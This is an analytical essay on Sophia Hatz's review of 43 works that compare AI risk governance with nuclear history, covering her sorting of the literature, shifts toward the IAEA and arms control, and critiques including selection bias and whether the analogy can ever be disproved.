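Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, makes the most careful defence of the comparison in her review of 43 works. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly used nuclear history or theory, then added works from the reference lists. She left out works that did not engage seriously with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or argued only for extending existing law to AI weapons.

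Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- how scientists and governments first dealt with a transformative technology, as in the studies of Szilárd and the Baruch Plan
- strategy between rival states, including MAIM
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the most common model
- safety rules within a country, which mostly draw on nuclear power

The works on domestic safety have less to do with the bomb and are more optimistic. Some propose requiring AI developers to prove that a system's risk is below a set limit, as nuclear power station operators must. In another, Cristian Trout uses nuclear insurance law to decide who should pay after an AI disaster.

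Hatz also noticed that early studies mostly examined the 1940s, when people were trying to foresee and prevent a danger, while more recent ones look at the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. She suggests that AI has developed so quickly that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can study it. Another possible reason is that governments began asking for practical advice, and it is easier to recommend an existing agency as a model than the foresight of individual physicists.

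She defends comparing such different technologies partly because the comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. Eoghan Stafford and co-authors, for example, combined a model of arms races with one of patent races. They found that safety work can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. The comparison also provides warnings about what will not work and precedents for bold proposals.

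Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be informative even where the two differ, which answers critics who list the differences and conclude that the comparison is useless. For example, someone who finds that the IAEA's methods would not work on software has learned something about AI. Most of the works that Hatz reviewed recognise the differences and adapt the nuclear model instead of copying it. Baker, for example, concentrates on hardware.

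The fact that scholars learn from the comparison is a weaker answer to those who think it does harm. Horowitz and Kahn complain that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures. Scholars who learned from the comparison might also have learned more elsewhere. Tooze worries that people take comfort from a half-remembered story. Academics who spend thirty pages on the limits of a parallel may avoid that mistake, but a politician who mentions arms control in a speech can easily make it.

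Hatz's selection of works also favours her conclusion. She included only works that seriously used a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so she selected people who had already found the comparison worth pursuing. Someone who considered it and gave up would probably not be among the 43. Researchers could test the comparison's value by giving similar groups different histories to work with, such as nuclear weapons, aviation and biotechnology, and having independent judges compare the policies each group proposes.

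Learning from both likeness and difference also means that no outcome would count against the comparison. A nuclear policy can serve as a model if it succeeded, as a warning if it failed, and as a lesson in how AI differs if it doesn't apply. For example, Boudreaux and his colleagues use the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that favour the leading country, while Nicholas Emery-Xu and others revive the ideas behind it as a precedent for ambitious control of AI. Both readings are reasonable. Choosing between them requires knowing whether China and the United States could accept such control today, which the events of 1946 cannot settle.
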